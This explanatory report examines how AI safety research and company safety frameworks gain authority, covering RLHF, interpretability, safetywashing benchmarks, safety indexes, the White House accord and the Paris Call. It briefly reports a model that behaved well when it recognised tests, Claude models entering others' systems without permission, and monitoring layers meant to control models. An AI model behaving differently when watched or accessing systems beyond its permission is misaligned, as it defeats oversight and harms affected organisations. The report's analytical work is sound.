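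The researchers had a safety reason to want commercial success. They worried that alignment training would make models worse at other tasks, an "alignment tax" that would tempt companies to use more capable but unaligned models. They reduced this loss by mixing some of the training originally used for GPT-3 into the third step. By their reasoning, a safety method's popularity with customers helps make it effective, because companies are more likely to use it.

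### What happened to RLHF once it sold products

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and other companies adopted the method. The LessWrong dataset of safety grants and events also includes counts of papers on the preprint site arXiv whose titles or abstracts contain chosen phrases.

| Year | RLHF and related methods | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|
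| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

Papers on RLHF increased 71-fold in four years, while safety papers overall increased elevenfold. Part of the difference arises because few people used any of the search terms in 2021. These include newer terms such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. Interpretability papers increased 19-fold between 2020, when there were about 34, and 2025, but since 2021 they have grown slightly more slowly than safety papers overall.

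One could see this as a victory for safety research. A method that safety researchers had developed to communicate human goals to machines became normal engineering, and some of its inventors gained prominence as it spread. By late 2025 one of them, Paul Christiano, was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. He seems to have converted scientific reputation into public authority, although he had also founded a research organisation in the meantime and might have got the job without RLHF.

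The other possibility is that the method succeeded and its safety purpose faded. A researcher who uses DPO to make a model write better code doesn't need to mention safety. One could test this by reading a sample of the 1,777 papers and counting how many try to reduce some harm, but nobody appears to have published such a count. The credit for an RLHF paper clearly no longer depends on safety researchers' approval. Bourdieu's theory describes that change well, but it isn't needed to explain why companies adopted RLHF, since the method was cheap and customers liked the results.

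### What interpretability researchers look for

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which activations represent which concepts and how the model combines them. Examining one neuron at a time seldom works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

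A sparse autoencoder is one way around this problem. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total size of the f's. The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers hope each remaining pattern will match a concept a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge and released a version of its model Claude with that pattern amplified. This version kept mentioning the bridge in conversations.

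Steering is a simpler method that changes a model's activations as it runs. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference as the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, presents this as a case where looking inside a model made a safety test useful again after it had stopped working. It also warns that it is hard to be sure such a change removes only the model's awareness of being tested.

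### How interpretability gained its following

In April 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay calling for more work on interpretability, for reasons that went well beyond safety. The law requires an explanation for some decisions, AI models find patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists can't yet understand, and it is harder to judge whether an opaque system is sentient. With so many possible uses, interpretability can win support from people who care little about AI risk.

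Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They wrote that interpretability should get attention based on its track record, not mainly because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers like it. Their claim is milder than the charge of groupthink that others have drawn from it. The evidence on money is weak. The LessWrong dataset lists very little grant money for interpretability, but it does not record what Anthropic pays its own researchers, who may have had more influence than any grant.

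Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods, which wastes time and denies the original researchers credit. But Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for supervisors had led some of those specialists to embrace mechanistic interpretability. Transformer quotes their summary: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." By Bourdieu's reasoning, a language researcher who adopts the new label gains students and funding for skills they already have.

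Newcomers and academics were also not completely separate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and non-profits, as well as from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. Established academics were therefore willing to sign the field's statement of its own problems, though a large joint paper is little evidence of how often the average newcomer reads older work.

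### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt, on technical grounds, that anyone could explain a leading model's behaviour in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases that matter most for safety, since the model's parameters fill a file measured in terabytes. They list methods that had looked promising and then failed, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a model to its decision. Researchers found in 2020 that replacing parts of the model with random numbers hardly changed some of these maps, so those maps could not have shown what the model had learned.

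Google DeepMind's team reached some of the same conclusions from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of patterns. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a better score mattered. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted to having learned little in the first half of that year.

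The team then tested autoencoders on tasks that other methods could also attempt. It expected detectors built from them to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were good at suggesting new hypotheses, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving autoencoders lower priority, and later that year it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI, looks for a related task that it can test on current models, and tries the simplest method first. Researchers following their curiosity aim to check after two weeks whether they have found anything testable.

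The team changed its aim but still works on interpretability. It still thinks ambitious reverse-engineering is a reasonable bet for some people and reports real but partial progress, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports each side, because work on the model's internals was useful, but the method that worked resembles the "top-down" approach Hendrycks had been promoting.

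Bourdieu's theory helps explain the change in how the team judged its work. Reconstruction error mattered only to people who built autoencoders. On a shared task, a rival method that used fewer resources won, and Bourdieu thought this kind of competition made a scientific result worth trusting. The team also says it does not mind losing the name "mechanistic interpretability", but argues that its members' skills and tastes transfer well to other problems. Bourdieu would expect specialists to say that, but the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests they have a point. Google may also have wanted more practical research, although the team cites only the disappointing results and the new opportunities that better models offered.

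### Whether safety has a measure of merit of its own

Safety researchers would have their own criterion for judging models if they had a score that ranked models differently from the usual measures of ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested whether existing safety benchmarks provided such a score. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, such as Llama-3 70B, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

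They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
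| GPQA | Supervising systems on questions too hard for most people | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round a model's refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Hendrycks had helped create both ETHICS, which did badly in the analysis, and WMDP, which did well, so the results did not simply favour the group's own work.

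The figures near the threshold are uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from just below zero to above 0.6, even before accounting for several models coming from the same developers.

Sometimes the scoring rule creates the correlation with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which in a simple form equals the calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer is right. If one model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better on a measure meant to assess honesty about its limits. On one set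 of questions, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues also suggest how ordinary capability research comes to count as safety research. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the label by association, companies want to appear responsible, and applicants describe their projects in terms that grantmakers like. They call the decision about what is relevant to safety "often sociological rather than scientific", which is close to Bourdieu's idea of consecration. They give no data on how often capability research gets the safety label in these ways. Researchers could test the effect of association by removing the names from a set of papers and asking experts which ones were about safety.

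### Two readings of a high correlation

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, the benchmark may actually be measuring capability. GPQA is the clearest example because, whatever its designers' purpose, a model's score is the number of questions it answers correctly.

It may also mean that more capable models are safer in the respect being tested. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer people false information about their drugs, which helps patients whether or not the test is called a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility and conclude that safety researchers should then work on something else, because ordinary progress will probably solve the problem without them. A benchmark can therefore measure safety well but be a poor guide to what safety researchers have contributed.

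Correlations across models can't separate these readings. Companies that spend the most on computing may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if neither kind of spending affected the other's results. A better test is to apply a safety technique to one model and check which scores change. The InstructGPT study did roughly this. Human preference generally rises with capability, yet people preferred the outputs of a small model with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, so the technique must have made a difference. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

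### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Later researchers have confirmed part of the 2024 result and also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks with the same safety label often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept they were supposed to measure.

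The study's best example is BBQ, which is often the only test of bias that companies report when they release a model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

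Refusing harmful requests does seem to be a separate quality, but models that refuse more of them also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern among 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. An overall safety ranking would therefore depend on the weight given to each factor.

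Results for AI agents, which act through software tools, also depend on the measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The correlation between R-Judge results and general knowledge was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to both kinds of record, but only 0.16 when they looked at safe records alone. They also found that one of their own early results did not hold up with more models. The correlation between R-Judge results and results on a test of harmful actions was −0.64 among the first seven models,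 but 0.02 among 18.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and avoiding harmful actions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five tests of harmful answers on 13 models. The tests ranked the same models as safest and least safe, but the ranks of models that developers had modified with further training were unstable.

Some of this disagreement is about values. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a safety benchmark contains a judgement about what counts as harm, and that the knowledge that helps a chemistry student can also help a poisoner. Researchers used to count a refusal as the safe response to a harmful question, but according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), recent work also assesses whether the answer is helpful, for example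 by explaining the refusal. This newer definition of safety may be better, and it is also closer to what customers want.

Safety researchers therefore have several measures that differ from capability, but no agreed way to combine them. A field can be autonomous in Bourdieu's sense without a single score, as poetry is. But without one, outsiders find it harder to tell good safety research from bad, and rely more on the reputation of whoever produced it.

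### Papers, prizes, citations and jobs

Counting papers is the easiest way to compare safety with capability research. About 6.3% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller searched concerned safety or ethics, so safety's own share must be smaller. The LessWrong dataset has no yearly total for AI research as a whole, so it can't show whether safety's share is rising. Paper counts also measure activity rather than prestige, which depends on how other researchers receive the papers.

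There is no good published count of how many prizes at NeurIPS and ICML, the two best-known machine-learning conferences, went to safety papers and how many to capability papers. Even a careful count would need many years of data. If judges gave 25 prizes without regard to subject, there would be about a 20% chance (0.937²⁵) that none went to the 6.3% of papers on safety or ethics. Some papers would also be hard to classify. The paper that introduced DPO was a runner-up for NeurIPS's main award in 2023, and it could count as safety because of the method's origins or as capability because of how most people now use it.

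Citations have the same problem, since every paper that uses RLHF to improve a product may cite Christiano and colleagues. A fair comparison would match safety and capability papers by year, conference and institution size, and would treat RLHF separately. No such study seems to exist. Companies' publicity is better documented, and safety gets little recognition there, since none of the benchmarks in the 2025 release announcements tested it.

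There are few figures on hiring. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, with no matching estimate for capability research. Applications to the MATS fellowship have multiplied, but so has interest in AI jobs generally. A useful comparison would need the number of applicants per post, pay and promotion rates for both kinds of researcher at the same company, which the frontier labs don't publish.

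A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are recollections of people who have left. OpenAI could test them against its own records by comparing how long papers on AI's benefits and papers on its downsides wait for approval, and how often reviewers reject each kind.

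## Company safety frameworks and who gives them authority

Outsiders who can't assess safety research often judge an AI company by its promises. Since 2023 the frontier labs have put many of these promises into safety frameworks, which match safeguards to their models' dangerous abilities. A framework also distinguishes a company from rivals with looser rules or none. Bourdieu wrote nothing about such documents, but his theory suggests treating a framework as a position in a contest for recognition.

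A company can't give its rules much authority by itself. Several outside bodies now offer to judge those rules, including government institutes, a non-profit that grades companies, and the auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire.

### How a framework works

The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with ordinary scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for signs of it. If a model comes close to having that ability, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

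Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI. The policy's levels imitate the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. The filters used at this level take computing power and block some legitimate questions, so the company seems to have given something up to follow the policy.

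Aviation and nuclear power often use numerical limits on risk, but AI companies typically don't, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. When a threshold refers only to a "significant" increase in danger, honest experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and the company decides.

### What companies have strengthened and weakened

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), an article from November, cites the following versions.

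| Company | Version | Stronger than before | Weaker than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Risk reports, with procedures for outside review | Pledge to hold back a model until safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Written reports on safeguards as well as abilities | No longer tracks persuasion as a danger; may adjust its rules if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
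| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control | Pledge to pause |
| Meta | Superintelligence Scaling Framework 2.1, October 2026 | Provisions on loss of control | Pledge to pause |

All four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts".

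Anthropic changed the most prominent pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a roadmap for the company, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

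GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints instead of maintaining commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable, since a false promise misleads everyone who relies on it. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and outsiders can't rely much on a pledge that the company revises as that moment approaches. The value of Anthropic's old pledge depended largely on how others would have reacted to a pause. If rivals had carried on, Anthropic would have removed one source of danger and lost influence over the rest. A pause could have done much more good if it had alarmed governments into acting.

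### What Anthropic gained by going first

Anthropic's policy quickly influenced how governments talked about AI safety. Less than six weeks after it appeared, the British government published a paper on good practice that included "responsible capability scaling". Days later, Dario Amodei told the AI summit at Bletchley Park that such policies were a prototype for regulation. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In Bourdieu's terms, Anthropic had helped to define what counts as responsible conduct, using a definition that it already met.

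Once a dozen companies have copied the idea of a safety framework, having one earns a company little distinction, though lacking one makes it look careless. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish one. In Bourdieu's account, avant-garde artists also lost distinction when others took up their style, and they responded by inventing something new. Anthropic's risk reports could be a similar response, though criticism of its earlier policy would also explain them.

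Companies that imitated earlier safety frameworks copied only parts of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an Oxford comparison which found that frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in their terms and level of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the governance rules in these documents and gave Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. Microsoft and Amazon have long experience of corporate governance and could probably have written fuller rules, but they may have had less reason to, since companies with less capable models face less outside pressure.

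Going first also has disadvantages. Navaie argues that a laboratory that accepts demanding checks alone falls behind its competitors in funding, hiring and market position. His argument concerns research standards such as hostile replication, but it applies at least as well to a promise to stop work when safeguards are not ready. The early advocates hoped that this promise would speed up safety work. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, recalls wanting to make companies treat safeguards as urgent. A rule against training the next model without safeguards would do that, but only if staff believed that the company would stop.

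AI companies can copy a rival's weaker safety commitments as well as its stronger ones. GovAI worries that other companies will use the new version of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI had already reserved the right, ten months earlier, to adjust its rules in response to a rival, so Anthropic did not start the trend.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It publishes the AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, used public documents and a company questionnaire to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety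 Index* (2026), so the grades do not cover the latest versions from Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
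| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None | No |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and each grade counted equally, raising one grade by one step would add about 0.3/42, or 0.007, to a company's score. Three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. The large gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more informative than these small differences.

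Anthropic weakened its pledge between the two editions but kept its overall C+ and first place. For safety frameworks alone it received a B−, ahead of OpenAI's C+. The reviewers criticised the change, but Anthropic's main rivals had also weakened their commitments, and the Index ranks companies against one another. A high rank may therefore mean little. In existential safety, which concerns the control of very powerful AI, the top grade was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI.

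More companies have responded to the Index over time. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) returned the questionnaire in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Cumming counted five respondents that December and called this a win for transparency (*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). Five answered again in 2026, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

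The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or the answers may give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. The Index also counts taking part in the survey as a separate indicator, so it rewards companies for accepting its authority. The reward seems small, because Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not.

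Four of the nine companies could apparently ignore the Index without much harm to themselves, which limits its power to consecrate. Nobody seems to have shown that a bad grade loses a company customers, staff or investment.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

The Index's reviewers read documents, while evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the models. These evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, so one that publishes harsh findings risks losing access. The developer gains some credit for giving permission, and OpenAI leads the Index in risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of external testers. A company that shuts out a respected evaluator may also look as if it has something to hide.

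Governments can offer a different kind of authority. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies that have "state-backed legitimacy" but no regulatory powers. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, and the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Some analysts told Araujo, Fort and Guest that the institutes' close relationship with industry was productive but might affect their impartiality.

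The British and US governments both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) now refers to "safety and/or security institutes", which have spread to more countries.

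The new names changed which researchers could claim the government's backing, although testing continued because weapons and cyberattacks were already central to it. Unlike a specialist in biased software, a specialist in cyberattacks could still point to an official institute with a matching title. Safety and ethics researchers had argued for years about which harms belong under "safety", and the British government settled the question for its own institute with an announcement.

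### Bourdieu on the power of the state

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate physical force. In *Rethinking the State* (1994), Bourdieu added a monopoly of legitimate symbolic violence, meaning the power to make people accept official categories as how things are. The most common example is a certificate, such as a medical licence. Hospitals and courts accept the licence as settling whether someone may practise, even if neighbours disagree about whether that person is a good doctor. In the lectures published as *On the State*, Bourdieu likened the state to a central bank that guarantees such certificates.

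Bourdieu also asked who certifies the certifier. A doctor's signature on a sick note counts because a university awarded the doctor a degree, and the degree counts because a ministry recognised the university. This chain has to end somewhere, and for Bourdieu it ends with the state.

If a company writes its own safety framework and judges its own compliance, the framework's authority comes only from the company. An outside auditor adds little authority if the company chooses the auditor and writes the standard. Companies also pay the financial auditors who examine them, but those auditors need a licence and apply public accounting rules, so investors don't have to rely on the company's choice alone.

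### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
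3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

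On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

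The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would apply. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes these standards as "internal". The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on best practice, so common standards may follow. For now, the president lends the arrangement his prestige without guaranteeing any particular auditor or result. Bourdieu's theory implies that a company will gain some credit from the signing ceremony, but that its audit will carry much less weight than an official licence.

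The American government has used stronger powers elsewhere. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of worries about cyberattacks, and later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". Officials can evidently delay a product without a formal licensing law. But they kept their framework for reviewing models confidential, so although they can use it to stop a dangerous model, the public can't know what standard an approved model has met. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked Trump to publish the framework.

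Congress is considering something closer to Bourdieu's licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and give the regulator power to block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 formally gives governments a larger role. Its signatories commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation and oversight by those authorities (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies.

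The promises specific to developers are looser. Companies will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc counts six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the declaration remained open to new signatories. Later signatures could explain the extra governments on the Dutch list, but not the absence of Sakana AI.

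Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements. Google and Meta signed only the American one, and neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call. China has its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which an official standards committee updated in September 2026. Bourdieu mostly wrote about a single national state whose titles everyone accepts. AI companies sell across borders and can seek recognition from whichever government suits them, so no government is clearly the final source of authority.

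### Imitation, law and real concern

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a different account of why organisations become alike. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises their three mechanisms as coercion through rules and dependence, imitation under uncertainty, and the influence of professions. Their examples of imitation include nineteenth-century Japan, whose government copied the French courts and the British navy. They also argued that early adopters of a new practice usually want better results, while later ones often adopt it to look legitimate.

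This describes the spread of frameworks well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, and several, including Meta, did so shortly before the February 2025 deadline. Nobody knew how to measure the risk of catastrophe, so copying an existing document was sensible. Researchers also move between the frontier labs and the non-profits that advise them, and take their ideas along. The frameworks seldom refer to the literature on risk management, so the influence probably came more from AI safety researchers than from professional risk managers. *Technohybridism* suggests a newer cause of similarity, which is that organisations increasingly draft documents with the same few AI models.

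DiMaggio and Powell's theory also explains the weakened pledges better than Bourdieu's does. None of the four companies kept its promise to pause and advertised the fact while the others retreated, though one should have if a strict framework brings valuable prestige. Bourdieu's theory can explain this only if a reputation for safety mattered less to each company than keeping up with its rivals.

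Some of what happened can be explained without sociology. California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework. If a model causes harm, a court may ask what a careful developer would have done, and a company that followed usual industry practice has a better defence. Lawyers would also prefer vague promises, because breaches of precise ones are easier to prove. The people who run these companies may also be worried. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. The accord specifically covers models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.

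### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Safeguards that outsiders cannot see would be the best test of real concern, because a company that mainly wants recognition will spend first on what it can announce. A company worried about theft will pay for internal security even if that work never appears in an index or the press. Evidence from employees, auditors and court documents could show which kind of spending a company put first.

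Comparing companies just below California's size threshold with those just above it would help to show the law's effect. If both groups publish frameworks equally often and equally fully, the law explains little. Drafts would show whether lawyers replaced numbers and deadlines with softer wording, which would help to assess the role of liability. If companies imitate one another, their frameworks should contain signs of it, such as thresholds copied from a rival whose models have different abilities. If companies seek prestige, leading ones should keep adding new commitments as rivals adopt the old ones, and should publicise these additions more than routine improvements.

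Companies' choice of auditors will provide some early evidence of their motives. A company that wants to find its own mistakes would give a demanding auditor access to unreleased models and let it publish criticism, while one that wants only the credit has reason to pick a lenient firm and publish a favourable summary.

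## The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI

Many of the people best placed to find faults in a company's AI models work for that company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on AI safety for years. In Bourdieu's account, recognition from peers gives a scientist authority. But that authority may not protect researchers at OpenAI, because the company owns the models and computing power and decides what research they can publish.

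### Superalignment and the review of publications

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, who had helped develop RLHF. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. A fast-growing company can keep such a promise while the team's share of its computing power falls. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 400 a year later, the team's 20 units would be only 5%.

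Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, named them as the two employees whose exit would most damage confidence in the company's handling of advanced AI, but their reputation had not secured the team's future. Leike said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI responded to the departures with reassurances about safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

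The Next Web reports that OpenAI also disbanded two later teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment, Superalignment's successor, in February 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, favours placing safety work inside the research teams. This could help, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a less flattering pattern in technology companies, in which, after employees speak out, the company dissolves their team and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

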